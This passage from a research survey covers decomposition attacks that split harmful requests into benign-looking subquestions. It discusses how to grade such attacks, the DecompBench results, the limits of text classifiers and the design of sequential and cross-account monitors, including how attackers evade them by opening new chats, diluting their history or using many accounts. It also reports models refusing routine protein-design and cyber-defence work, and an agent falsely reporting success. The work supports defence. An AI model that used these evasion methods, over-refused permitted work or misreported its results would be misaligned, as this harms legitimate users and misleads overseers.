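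As of October 2026, no company is known to use randomised response or any other mechanism proven to limit this kind of leakage. Glukhov and colleagues did not test randomised response on a language model.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning might lead to a practical way to limit leakage if researchers could prove guarantees for it. But decomposition still worked about as well on their unlearned copy of Llama 3.1 70B as on the original, and the copy lost other knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 76.0 percent, and its score on hazardous chemistry fell by ten points even though the unlearning data did not include chemistry. They lacked the computing power to tune the method, so a more careful attempt might have preserved more general knowledge.

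### Later work

No later paper appears to have corrected the composition theorem or built a working mechanism on it. In a related result, Bai and colleagues proved that, in the framework they studied, leakage is sure to add up safely only if a mechanism also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They didn't consider language models. If something similar holds for information censorship, no reply could be much more likely when the forbidden answer is right than when it is wrong. Randomised response, as Glukhov and colleagues define it, would fail that test because a model that always tells the truth when it answers never confirms a wrong answer.

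To reduce leakage, Kaneko and Baldwin propose that providers use measured leakage to decide how many queries to allow and whether to show users the model's reasoning and token probabilities. In their tests, attackers used the reasoning and probabilities to search for a successful prompt, and hiding them slowed the attacks. Hiding them would probably help less against a decomposition attack, because the information the attacker needs is in the answers.

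Fairoze and colleagues conclude that protecting secrets in a model's context may require information-theoretic guarantees on how the model generates text. Information censorship might be more practical for these secrets. A company that gives its assistant a customer's account number knows the exact secret and can calculate how likely a stranger is to guess it. Most users also have no legitimate need for anyone else's number, so withholding it does them little harm.

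## How should the reassembled answer be graded?

A decomposition attack succeeds only if the answers combine into something useful, so researchers should grade the reassembled answer. Averaging the grades of the separate answers would exaggerate the danger. If an attack needs five answers and each is independently usable 90 percent of the time, the attack succeeds only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

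To match the attack, researchers should also ask each subquestion in a fresh session and combine the answers outside the model under test. In a single conversation, the model might refuse a later question because of earlier ones, or do some of the combining itself.

### Four ways of grading

Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge because each question has a marked answer. To correct for lucky guesses, researchers can assume that an attacker either knows the answer or guesses at random among four options. The share of answers the attacker knows is then (score − 0.25)/0.75. Brown and colleagues' trained attacker scored 50.6 percent with GPT-5's help, which would mean it knew about 34 percent of the answers. But choosing an option is much easier than writing out a procedure. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, sampled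 807 responses from five jailbreak datasets and found that about 40 percent set out ordered steps. A multiple-choice score can't show whether an attacker would get such steps right and in the right order.

A language model can grade free text against a rubric. In StrongREJECT, a published rubric that Liao and colleagues used for their ratings from 0 to 1, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

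(1 − r) × (c + s − 2)/8.

A response with ratings of 4 and 5 scores 0.875. Neither rating depends directly on whether the response is correct. The threshold for success also varies between studies. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaks, only the top rating on a five-point scale counts as success. Two people who graded 100 of the responses agreed with the judge about success 95 and 96 percent of the time. A rubric judge can therefore apply a standard much as people would, but this agreement doesn't show that the responses are correct if the standard leaves out correctness.

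Pairwise preference, in which a judge picks the more useful of two reassembled answers, helps when most ratings are close to the maximum, as they were in Liao and colleagues' study. It can rank two models but can't show that either model's answers would work. A model could win 80 percent of its comparisons with answers that are all useless if the other model's answers look worse.

Kaunismaa and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing every response with the same reference responses. Their judge looks at three or four subgoals of the task and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the response is as good as the references. On 120 pairs of chemistry responses, this "anchored comparison" agreed with human experts about which response was better 88 percent of the time. A rubric that counted technical keywords agreed 75 percent of the time, barely more than the 72 percent that always choosing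 the longer response would have achieved.

Executable tests give the clearest evidence that a product works. Sun and colleagues ran the assembled programs, and a researcher can also check whether an agent changed a database entry. Such tests suit tasks that end in software or a change to a computer system, but nobody can responsibly test instructions for a chemical weapon by following them. A program that passes may also fail against a real target, because the tests cover only what their writers thought to check.

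### Fluent but wrong, or too vague to use

Models sometimes respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds helpful but contains deliberate errors. Wu and colleagues collected 154 such answers and gave them to five automatic graders, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. Each grader scored between 57 and 96 percent of them as successful jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT was the most lenient. Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so a few of these verdicts may have been right.

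On a separate set of 262 responses, StrongREJECT agreed with human labels 92 percent of the time. But agreeing with people about whether a response counts as a jailbreak doesn't show that a grader can recognise a false answer.

Their own grader, SEAV, breaks a response into steps, checks each one by searching the web, and then checks their order. With Gemini as the judge, it still passed 42.2 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with 18.2 percent with GLM-5, so the choice of judge model can matter as much as the method.

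Order matters particularly in decomposition attacks because the combiner has to arrange material from answers the strong model wrote separately. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to procedures and rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5 percent of the procedures it had first passed. A plain language-model judge changed 71.9 percent of its verdicts, but it also changed 26.6 percent when the new order was valid, so some of the changes were due to inconsistency rather than the ordering error. SEAV did better, changing 61.0 percent of its verdicts when the new order was invalid and 9.6 percent when it was valid. None of these tests used answers assembled from several sessions.

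Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes, such as a wrong solvent, in good chemistry responses. The keyword rubric caught 10.5 percent of the mistakes, and the anchored comparison caught 50.9 percent. They also graded harmless procedures that experts had checked for a chemistry journal. The published procedures contained about 40 percent of the rubric's keywords, no more than Llama 3.3 70B's responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses contained 82 percent. Since the keywords came from strong models' responses, the rubric probably favored text that resembled those models' writing. The anchored comparison ranked the published procedures first.

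An answer can also be correct but too vague to follow. SEAV accepted instructions as vague as "tighten until secure". In a later check, Wu and colleagues found enough detail, such as quantities or named materials, in only 60.3 percent of the relevant responses.

These errors don't cancel out when researchers subtract a baseline. If a judge rewards fluent, specific-sounding text, it will probably overrate an answer built from a strong model's prose by more than it overrates the weak model's own attempt. The measured uplift then includes a gain in style. Researchers can estimate this error by mixing in answers they know are wrong and reporting how many the judge passes.

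### Controls

Even a perfect grader only scores the attack. To find out how much splitting the task gained, researchers need scores for the alternatives, on the same tasks and with the same grader:

- The weak model alone, given the whole task. Without this score, the attack gets credit for tasks the attacker could already do.
- The weak model answering its own subquestions. This control, which Jones and colleagues used, keeps the benefit of working in steps from passing for the strong model's help.
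- The strong model asked directly. If it simply answers, there was no refusal to get around.
- An unrestricted strong model, as a ceiling. Without one, a low score could pass for good safeguards when the tasks were too hard for the strong model anyway.
- An equal query budget for every method. A jailbreak that works once in ten tries has a 72 percent chance of working at least once in twelve, so comparing a single try with twelve subquestions would flatter the attack.
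- A check that each piece is benign in isolation. Otherwise the model may have answered an openly harmful question, which a better ordinary filter would have caught.

The ceiling is the hardest of these to obtain, because developers rarely give outsiders a version of their best model without refusals. Researchers can jailbreak the model instead, but that may make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which jailbreaks reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92 percent. If the ceiling is too low, the attack will seem to recover more of the strong model's ability than it does. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers, and on one task this closed about 180 percent of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. The answers came from Claude 4 Opus, but the ceiling was a jailbroken version of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

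They also ran a control for public information, in which they trained the weak model on open chemistry textbooks instead. This training helped little or made the model worse. A decomposition study could run a similar control by giving the weak model a search engine instead of the strong model.

### A worked example

Suppose a weak model completes 22 of 100 tasks alone and 51 with the attack, and an unrestricted strong model completes 90. The misuse uplift is 51 − 22 = 29 points. Kaunismaa and colleagues divide this kind of gain by the distance to the ceiling:

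(attack − weak model alone) / (ceiling − weak model alone) = 29/68, or about 43 percent.

The other controls can change what these numbers mean. If the weak model completes 34 tasks when it answers its own subquestions, then 12 of the 29 points come from working in steps, and the strong model's answers add the remaining 17, or 25 percent of the gap. If the strong model completes 45 tasks when asked directly with the same number of queries, splitting gains the attacker only six more tasks.

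The measured uplift also depends partly on chance. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the attack completed 35 that the weak model had failed and failed six that the weak model had completed, for an uplift of 29 points. The standard error of the difference is √(35 + 6 − 29²/100), or 5.7 tasks, so a 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about 18 to 40 points.

Researchers should report the uplift in points as well as the share of the gap, because the share becomes erratic when the gap is small. If a weak model completes 85 tasks alone and 89 with help, and the ceiling is 90, it has closed 80 percent of the gap by completing four more tasks. The share also depends on the grader. For the same attack with Llama 3.3 70B, Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated 38.8 percent with the anchored comparison and 61.5 percent with the keyword rubric.

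### DecompBench

The simulated company described earlier is part of DecompBench, a benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues that is on the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning. DecompBench has 253 tasks, which cover eight kinds of harm and split into 1,522 subtasks. Three guard models labelled nearly all the subtasks benign.

Each task has about four checkpoints, such as a new row in a database, and counts as completed only if the agent passes all of them. Programs check 74.9 percent of the checkpoints by inspecting the company's systems. For another 13.3 percent, a program extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content, and for the remaining 11.8 percent GPT-4o judges the record of the agent's actions. The results are in percent:

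| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Split task: refused at least one piece | Split task: completed | Split task: checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 68.3 | 87.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 70.2 |
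| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 | 64.5 |

The last two columns rank some agents differently. Qwen3-Coder-30B passed slightly more checkpoints than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks, because it more often finished only part of a task. The completion rate is the better measure for an attacker who needs the whole result, but checkpoints also matter to a company worried about damage done before a task is complete.

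Inspecting the systems also catches failures that an agent doesn't report. In one run, GPT-5-mini misread a colleague's reply and used the wrong value in every later step. It reported success throughout, but the evaluator found none of the required changes.

The parts that GPT-4o judged are less certain. A human reviewer agreed with it on 91.3 percent of a sample of 150 checkpoints. At that rate, GPT-4o would be wrong on about 22 of the benchmark's roughly 259 such checkpoints. If each error fell on a different task and changed its result, a completion rate could be off by as much as nine points. The 253 tasks also come from 101 templates, so they are less informative than 253 unrelated tasks. The difference of five or six points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may therefore not be real, but the change from refusing whole tasks to completing split ones is far too large to explain this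 way.

Kothamasu and colleagues included three of the controls above: the weak model alone, the strong model asked directly, and the check on the pieces. The weak model completed none of the whole tasks but passed 5.9 percent of their checkpoints. It did not attempt the subtasks, so it may have been able to do some of them. The study did not include an unrestricted version of each agent as a ceiling. Agents also got one session for a whole task but about six for a split one. Repeated attempts at the whole tasks might have got past a few refusals, though an agent that refuses more than 90 percent of those tasks probably wouldn't reach 60 percent completion with six tries.

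### What does a success rate above 90 percent mean?

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, reported some of the highest success rates for splitting harmful requests. They used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful prompts, and six models that were already old by then. One model played three roles in each test, writing the subquestions, answering them and combining the answers. These are the percentages of attempts that their judge counted as successful:

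| Model | Asked directly | Split into subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.0 | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.2 | 93.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 26.4 | 92.7 |
| Llava-7B | 22.1 | 86.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5 | 77.5 |

The rates were stable over five runs, with standard deviations below three points. But the judge, Mixtral 8x7B, was instructed to count a response as successful if it addressed the request in any way, including through fiction or with disclaimers, and as failed only if it refused or was unrelated. A score of 95.4 percent therefore means GPT-3.5-Turbo almost always ended up engaging with the request. Srivastav and Zhang checked a small number of verdicts by hand but did not test whether the final text was correct or useful.

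The combiner could also have written the harmful content from its own knowledge, since it saw the original request together with the answers. Srivastav and Zhang describe its output as a reinterpretation of the answers rather than a simple combination or paraphrase. If the combiner did rely on its own knowledge, the subquestions may have worked mainly as a harmless-looking lead-in that made the model less likely to refuse. The target model wrote the forbidden text itself, so the last step was a jailbreak.

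To help settle where the content came from, researchers could give the combiner the original request with answers to unrelated questions. If the success rate stayed near 90 percent, the real answers would have contributed almost nothing. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, because relevant answers might supply knowledge or just make the combiner less likely to refuse. Using an unrestricted combiner for both runs would rule out the effect on refusals. The same comparison would help with Liao and colleagues' study, where the combiner also saw the original aim.

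The results do show that these models' refusals depended heavily on how the request was presented. This matters to companies that build products from several copies of one model, each with its own role. But the results are weak evidence about whether the answers to harmless questions gave anyone knowledge they lacked. Srivastav and Zhang also did not test newer reasoning models.

### What should a study report?

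Few of these problems are visible in a single success rate. A reader can judge a result only if the study states:

- where the tasks came from, and how many candidates the researchers discarded and why;
- which model and version split the task, answered the pieces and combined the answers, and whether the combiner saw the original aim;
- the grader's full instructions, its threshold for success, its agreement with experts and how many known wrong answers it passed;
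- the score for the attack and for each control, with the number of runs and an interval that allows for the choice of tasks;
- the number of queries per task, including retries and abandoned attempts;
- the refusals and guard-model flags in each campaign, and how often the same guard flags ordinary requests.

Query counts matter because two attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of effort from an attacker. *RedDarwin* reports the share of goals an attack achieves within a fixed query budget, separately from the share of individual responses that succeed. A decomposition study could report the share of goals achieved at several budgets, which would show whether most of the gain comes after five questions or after fifty.

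More queries also give the provider more chances to notice the attack. If a guard flags each subquestion independently with a probability of 2 percent, the chance of at least one flag rises from about 10 percent in a campaign of five questions to 70 percent in a campaign of 60. Studies should report how many campaigns finished without a flag next to the overall success rate, because a provider that reviews an account after its first flag would need that number.

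## Can an attacker's questions be told from legitimate research?

Sometimes an attacker and an honest user need exactly the same help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private Python codebase for common vulnerabilities. The results would help an engineer fix the code or an attacker break in. Sun and colleagues point out that a filter given only the text has to treat identical requests alike, however well it is trained.

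A text classifier can at best estimate what share of the people who send a given request are attackers. Suppose one in 10,000 is an attacker. The provider can answer everyone, refuse everyone, or refuse some at random. Refusing a random half would stop the attacker half the time and turn away about 5,000 honest people. To do better, the provider needs evidence from outside the text, such as who is asking or what else they have asked.

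### When the pieces give the goal away

Real attacks are often easier to spot because the pieces can keep traces of the original task, most clearly a stated aim. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful and give no medical or defensive reason. Seven of the 19 models they tested refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of these prompts but only 3.8 percent of similar prompts about ordinary human proteins, so it could usually tell the two apart when the aim was explicit.

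A subquestion can also keep a telltale word, such as "false" in the one about emergency alerts, or concern a subject that few people ask about. GPT-5 refused more than half of the subquestions in Brown and colleagues' biology test, although most of them were close to benign questions in another model's internal activations.

Wording is poor evidence of intent, because the attacker chooses it. In an example from the content-based framework, three leading models refused a request and then complied with a version that differed only in its preamble. The framework therefore judges a request by five properties:

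- how much the answer would contribute to an attack;
- how risky that attack would be;
- how much the answer would help defenders;
- how often legitimate users ask for such help;
- how technically complex the request is.

A filter built this way should be harder to get past with a cover story, but it would still give the engineer and the attacker with the Python codebase the same score.

### Building matched benign requests

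If researchers tested a filter only on attacks and recipe questions, it could score well by blocking all network programming. Sun and colleagues therefore built matched benign requests for the pieces of their attacks:

1. They started with 1,152 requests from successful decomposition attacks. Each had obtained one working function.
2. Language models rewrote each request for an innocent setting, varying the language, the organisation and the tone.
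3. The researchers sent the rewritten requests to the protected model and ran the returned code through the tests that the attacker's function had passed. Of 45,629 responses, 26,817 passed, or about 59 percent.
4. They kept the 848 original requests that had at least ten passing alternatives, which gave them 25,977 matched requests.

The tests in the third step confirm that an honest user and an attacker would receive the same capability. For the main experiments, Sun and colleagues used only the 91 of 262 tasks in which every function had at least ten alternatives.

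They then tested what classifiers could recognise. A simple one that looks at words and short strings of characters distinguished requests for these functions from ordinary chatbot traffic with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC for separating the original attack requests from their benign counterparts was only 0.49 once a leftover from the construction process was removed. This was an identical 162-character opening on every benign counterpart, and with it in place the separation was almost perfect. Removing it also lowered the score of a guard model, Granite Guardian 3.1, from 0.66 to 0.50. These classifiers could recognise, to differing degrees, which requests asked for the relevant functions, but not which of those requests came from an attack.

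Text can reveal which model wrote a request, but that didn't help the defender here. Both classifiers rated requests from the attacker's own model as less suspicious than those from the commercial model that wrote most of the matched requests.

All of these requests are synthetic. Sun and colleagues note that public datasets don't show which users combined their answers, so they couldn't take matched requests from real traffic. The typical matched request is more than 6,000 characters (roughly a thousand words), much longer than most people's questions. The comparison included only 81 original attack requests, and the 95 percent interval around 0.49 runs from 0.42 to 0.55, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

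The design of the main experiments also creates part of the difficulty. For each function, Sun and colleagues rotated which of the interchangeable requests counted as the attacker's and kept the text the same, so a defence that relies only on text has to perform at chance. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who can word a request as any customer would, but a clumsier attacker would be easier to catch. Attackers' requests probably also overlap less with legitimate ones in biology, because the tasks in these experiments are small programming functions with many innocent uses.

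### Ten attackers among a million users

Even when the text contains some evidence of an attack, most flags will be wrong because attackers are so rare. Suppose that ten of a provider's million users are attackers, and that a detector catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users. If the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 1,100 honest users for each attacker.

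The table shows how much lower the false-positive rate would have to be, if the detector still caught nine of the ten attackers:

| False-positive rate | Honest users flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a detector that flags fewer honest users normally misses more attackers as well.

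A provider could apply a second check to everyone the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about eight attackers and 100 honest users would remain flagged. But two checks of the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

Error rates per request also differ from error rates per user. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a legitimate user who sends 50 requests has a 39 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

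A filter with a low overall false-positive rate can also seriously affect a small group of legitimate users. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulated traffic streams, matched requests made up only 0.061 percent of the benign requests. A filter that blocked all of them and nothing else would have a false-positive rate of 0.061 percent, but it would refuse everyone with a legitimate need for those functions. Sun and colleagues therefore report refusals of matched requests separately from refusals of ordinary traffic.

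### What refusals cost legitimate work

Weidener and colleagues measured refusals in protein design, a field that produces medicines and industrial enzymes. They wrote 47 tasks in three versions each, with the same kind of request but a different target. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein. The borderline version concerns a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. All three present the work as legitimate research. Each model received every prompt five times in May 2026. These are some of the refusal rates, in percent:

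| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Only a minority of the 19 models refused benign prompts heavily, and 13 refused at most 6 percent of them. The four Claude models refused 10.1 percent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6 percent of benign requests to design an enzyme. Almost all of their refusals came with the same kind of reason. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a general filter, but they can't tell whether the refusals came from the models themselves or from filters around them.

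Weidener and colleagues, who work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, also report their own experience. They say one provider answered prompts that another flatly refused in the same week, on tasks their field considers routine. A refusal can stop an entire automated project. If a project has four steps, each with a 10 percent chance of refusal, it will fail about a third of the time.

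The study is better evidence of the downsides of refusals than of how well models recognise danger. Its main score for judgement is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, and Grok 4.20 has the highest score. But the dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote or a diagnostic test. A model can therefore score higher by refusing some people who are working on defences.

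Security work has a similar problem, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate defensive requests that contained security-sensitive terms. The prompts came from real defenders in a sanctioned contest, so there is little doubt about their purpose. According to the paper, the problem is worse for autonomous agents, which can't ask a person to clarify a request halfway through a task.

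### General help without the operational detail

If a provider can't tell who is asking, it can try to give an answer that would be acceptable for anyone to have. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described earlier, is meant to produce such answers. The policy's criterion is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

Yuan and colleagues compare two models' answers to a question about the electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The older model, o3, supplied the numbers. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to the manufacturer's data and the fire-safety codes, and offered a circuit template without values. A licensed fireworks technician can get the numbers from the supplier, who is better able than the model to check the licence.

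OpenAI tested the method by training two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

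GPT-5's mistakes also seemed less serious than o3's. Of the biology answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

Researchers may find these answers less helpful than the graders did. On OpenAI's scale, an answer can score three out of four by addressing part of a request or suggesting a concrete alternative. Such an answer would suit a student who wants to understand a method, but not a scientist who needs the exact conditions for an experiment.

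Like GPT-5.2's partial refusals, a partial answer may still give an attacker something useful. Weidener and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help on 64.3 percent of the dual-use prompts. They think this deserves closer attention because such answers can combine a warning with substantive procedures. A count of partial answers doesn't show whether the model left out the information an attacker would need.

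*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, in which the model still refuses but gives an explanation and constructive alternatives. This should reveal less than a partial answer, though a researcher with a legitimate need would still have to look elsewhere.

### Access for vetted users

A provider can also check who its users are and relax the safeguards for those with a verified need. OpenAI has a programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has offered versions of one model with different safeguards. Two users can then get different answers to the same question, because the provider has evidence about them that isn't in the text.

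Vetting users could help a lot. Suppose 10,000 of the million users have a legitimate need for some sensitive capability, and all ten attackers want it too. Refusing everyone would turn away 10,000 honest people. If vetting admits 8,000 of them and one attacker, the provider turns away only 2,000 honest people and still stops nine attackers. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how good the vetting is, but a classifier that uses only the text could not achieve this when the requests are identical.

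Vetting favours people an institution will vouch for. A university virologist or an employee of a large security company can prove an affiliation fairly easily. An independent security researcher, a student or a scientist in a country the provider knows little about may not be able to, even if their reason for asking is equally good. Applicants also have to give up some privacy.

Attackers may steal a vetted account or work at a respectable institution. Vetting also assesses the person more than the project. The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked, for a more transmissible chikungunya virus, was part of scientific research, and the applicants might well have qualified for wider access. A provider could reduce this risk by approving a particular project or set of tools instead of lifting every restriction, but it would have to understand the project well enough to judge it.

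Vetting works for questions that few people need to ask, but many pieces of a decomposition attack are questions that almost anyone might ask. To restrict them, a provider would have to demand identification for questions about ordinary programming or textbook chemistry. Sun and colleagues list limited authorisation among the measures that could avoid the limits they prove for monitors, but warn that such measures also restrict access and that attackers may find ways around them.

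### More refusals or more leakage?

People who would accept more refusals can argue that missing an attacker is much worse than flagging an honest user. Suppose each of the nine attackers caught in the earlier example had a one in 10,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths. Stopping them would save nine lives on average. It would also interrupt about 10,000 honest users, many of whom could consult a colleague or a textbook instead. On those assumptions, a detector could be worth using even if more than 99.9 percent of its flags were wrong, as long as a flag leads to a refusal or a review and not to a ban.

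This calculation assumes that a refusal stops the attacker. If eight of the nine attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model, the refusals would save one life on average instead of nine. On Brown and colleagues' biology questions, GPT-5 added nothing to what the strongest open-weight model in the test could do alone. The case for refusing more is therefore strongest for questions that only the most capable safeguarded models can answer.

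People who would accept more leakage argue that refusals also cause harm. A defender who gets no help may leave a vulnerability open, and people die when a treatment is delayed, even if no one can identify them. Refusals can also drive honest users to less careful providers, as happened when a research platform began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The original provider then loses the customer and the chance to notice anything suspicious.

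They can also cite the change between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Refusals of benign protein-design prompts rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100 percent. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards in judgement. The added refusals clearly hinder researchers, but the study couldn't have detected a benefit, because it included no decomposition attacks and Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. If a stricter filter does stop such attacks, it will be by refusing requests that look benign.

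Neither position seems right for every subject. In biology, relatively few people need the most sensitive details, institutions can vouch for many of them, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. That favours strict safeguards for a narrow set of questions, with wider access for people who can show a need. In security, defenders routinely need the same help as attackers, and many work outside large institutions, so refusing them is more likely to do net harm. Stricter refusal would hardly be workable for the small programming functions in Sun and colleagues' study, because the provider would be refusing ordinary software development.

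## Can a monitor that remembers past queries catch it?

A monitor that remembers past queries often catches decomposition attacks, but not reliably. It catches more of them than a monitor that sees only the current query. However, the false-positive rates published so far are too high for a large provider to let such a monitor refuse requests automatically across its whole service.

### One conversation

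A sequential monitor rereads a conversation whenever a new message arrives and judges whether the requests so far add up to something harmful. It doesn't have to wait for the conversation to end, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, points out. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2025, and a dataset called DecomposedHarm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi used the dataset's agent tasks, of which 582 are harmful and 583 benign. A typical harmful task consists of seven requests. The dataset contains only the user's messages, so they had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools.

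They then tested 17 monitor configurations. These are some of the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at thresholds that flag at most 10 percent of benign conversations:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged (%) | First flag at the right time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without history | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 |
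| The agent's current action, with history | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Passages another model picked from the history | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 |
| The user's and tools' messages so far (a prompt from Chen and colleagues) | 0.945 | 94.4 | 13.6 |

History clearly helped, but the monitor without it still did surprisingly well, with an AUC of 0.904, far above the 0.76 that a specially trained Llama Guard reached on single subquestions. In these transcripts the agent eventually does something openly harmful, such as sending a phishing email, and a monitor can catch the task at that step. An attacker who only collects answers and combines them elsewhere never takes such a step where the monitor can see it, so the table probably overstates how well sequential monitors would do against that attacker.

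The last column counts a first flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the goal. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues treat early flags as errors because they interrupt an agent that hasn't yet done anything harmful. But a provider facing a decomposition attack may want to interrupt the agent before its first harmful act. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

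*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor meant to find the earliest turn at which the model's next answer would give the user enough for a harmful act. An audited database works in much the same way, refusing only the query whose answer would complete the equations. Users would get answers to the harmless early questions, but the monitor has to estimate how much is enough, and that depends on what the user already knows.

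Rereading also takes computing power. A monitor that starts from the beginning each time reads 2,485 messages over a 70-message conversation (1 + 2 + … + 70), although a provider can reuse some of the computation. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that looks at a fixed window of recent requests, modelled on Chen and colleagues' design. It handled less than a tenth as many requests per second as their own system, and the slowest 1 percent of requests waited nearly a second. It also flagged more than 10 percent of benign requests. But the test mixed requests from many anonymous users, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their monitor for a single conversation.

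### One user

An attacker can escape a monitor of this kind by opening a new chat for each question. Brown and colleagues (2025) therefore tested monitors that follow a user across chats. Their first version looked at a window of the user's most recent prompts (fewer than 100). It worked when about half of an attacker's prompts belonged to the attack, but failed when the attacker mixed in many ordinary ones, because these pushed the attack prompts out of the window.

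Their second version keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A Llama Guard trained on the attack scores each prompt, and a language model then reads the saved collection and labels the user harmful or benign. If it decides on harmful, the service denies the user's later requests. The AUC compares how well each model separated single prompts with how well it separated users:

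| Model that makes the decision | Single prompts | Users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Llama 3 70B was less accurate than the other model at judging single prompts but more accurate at judging a collection of them. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from material in its context. Even so, an AUC of 0.86 means it would rank an ordinary user as more suspicious than an attacker about one time in seven.

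Ordinary prompts can still dilute the buffer, because the model that fills it makes mistakes. Suppose an attacker has sent 400 prompts, 20 of them for the attack. At an AUC of 0.76, a benign prompt outranks an attack prompt in 24 percent of comparisons. On average, about 91 of the 380 benign prompts would rank above an attack prompt, and the buffer has room for only 30. Some attack prompts would get in, but many wouldn't. In the experiments, dilution raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier. Someone who uses a model all day for work would dilute their own history without trying.

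### Many accounts

An attacker with several accounts can leave just a few pieces in each one's history. Brown and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts. They designed it to catch the attack described earlier, in which a weak model supervises subagents running on GPT-5.2. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, could let this attack take more than twice as many actions before detection as older attacks. Their monitor handles a new request as follows:

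1. A standard monitor, running on GPT-4.1-mini, reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
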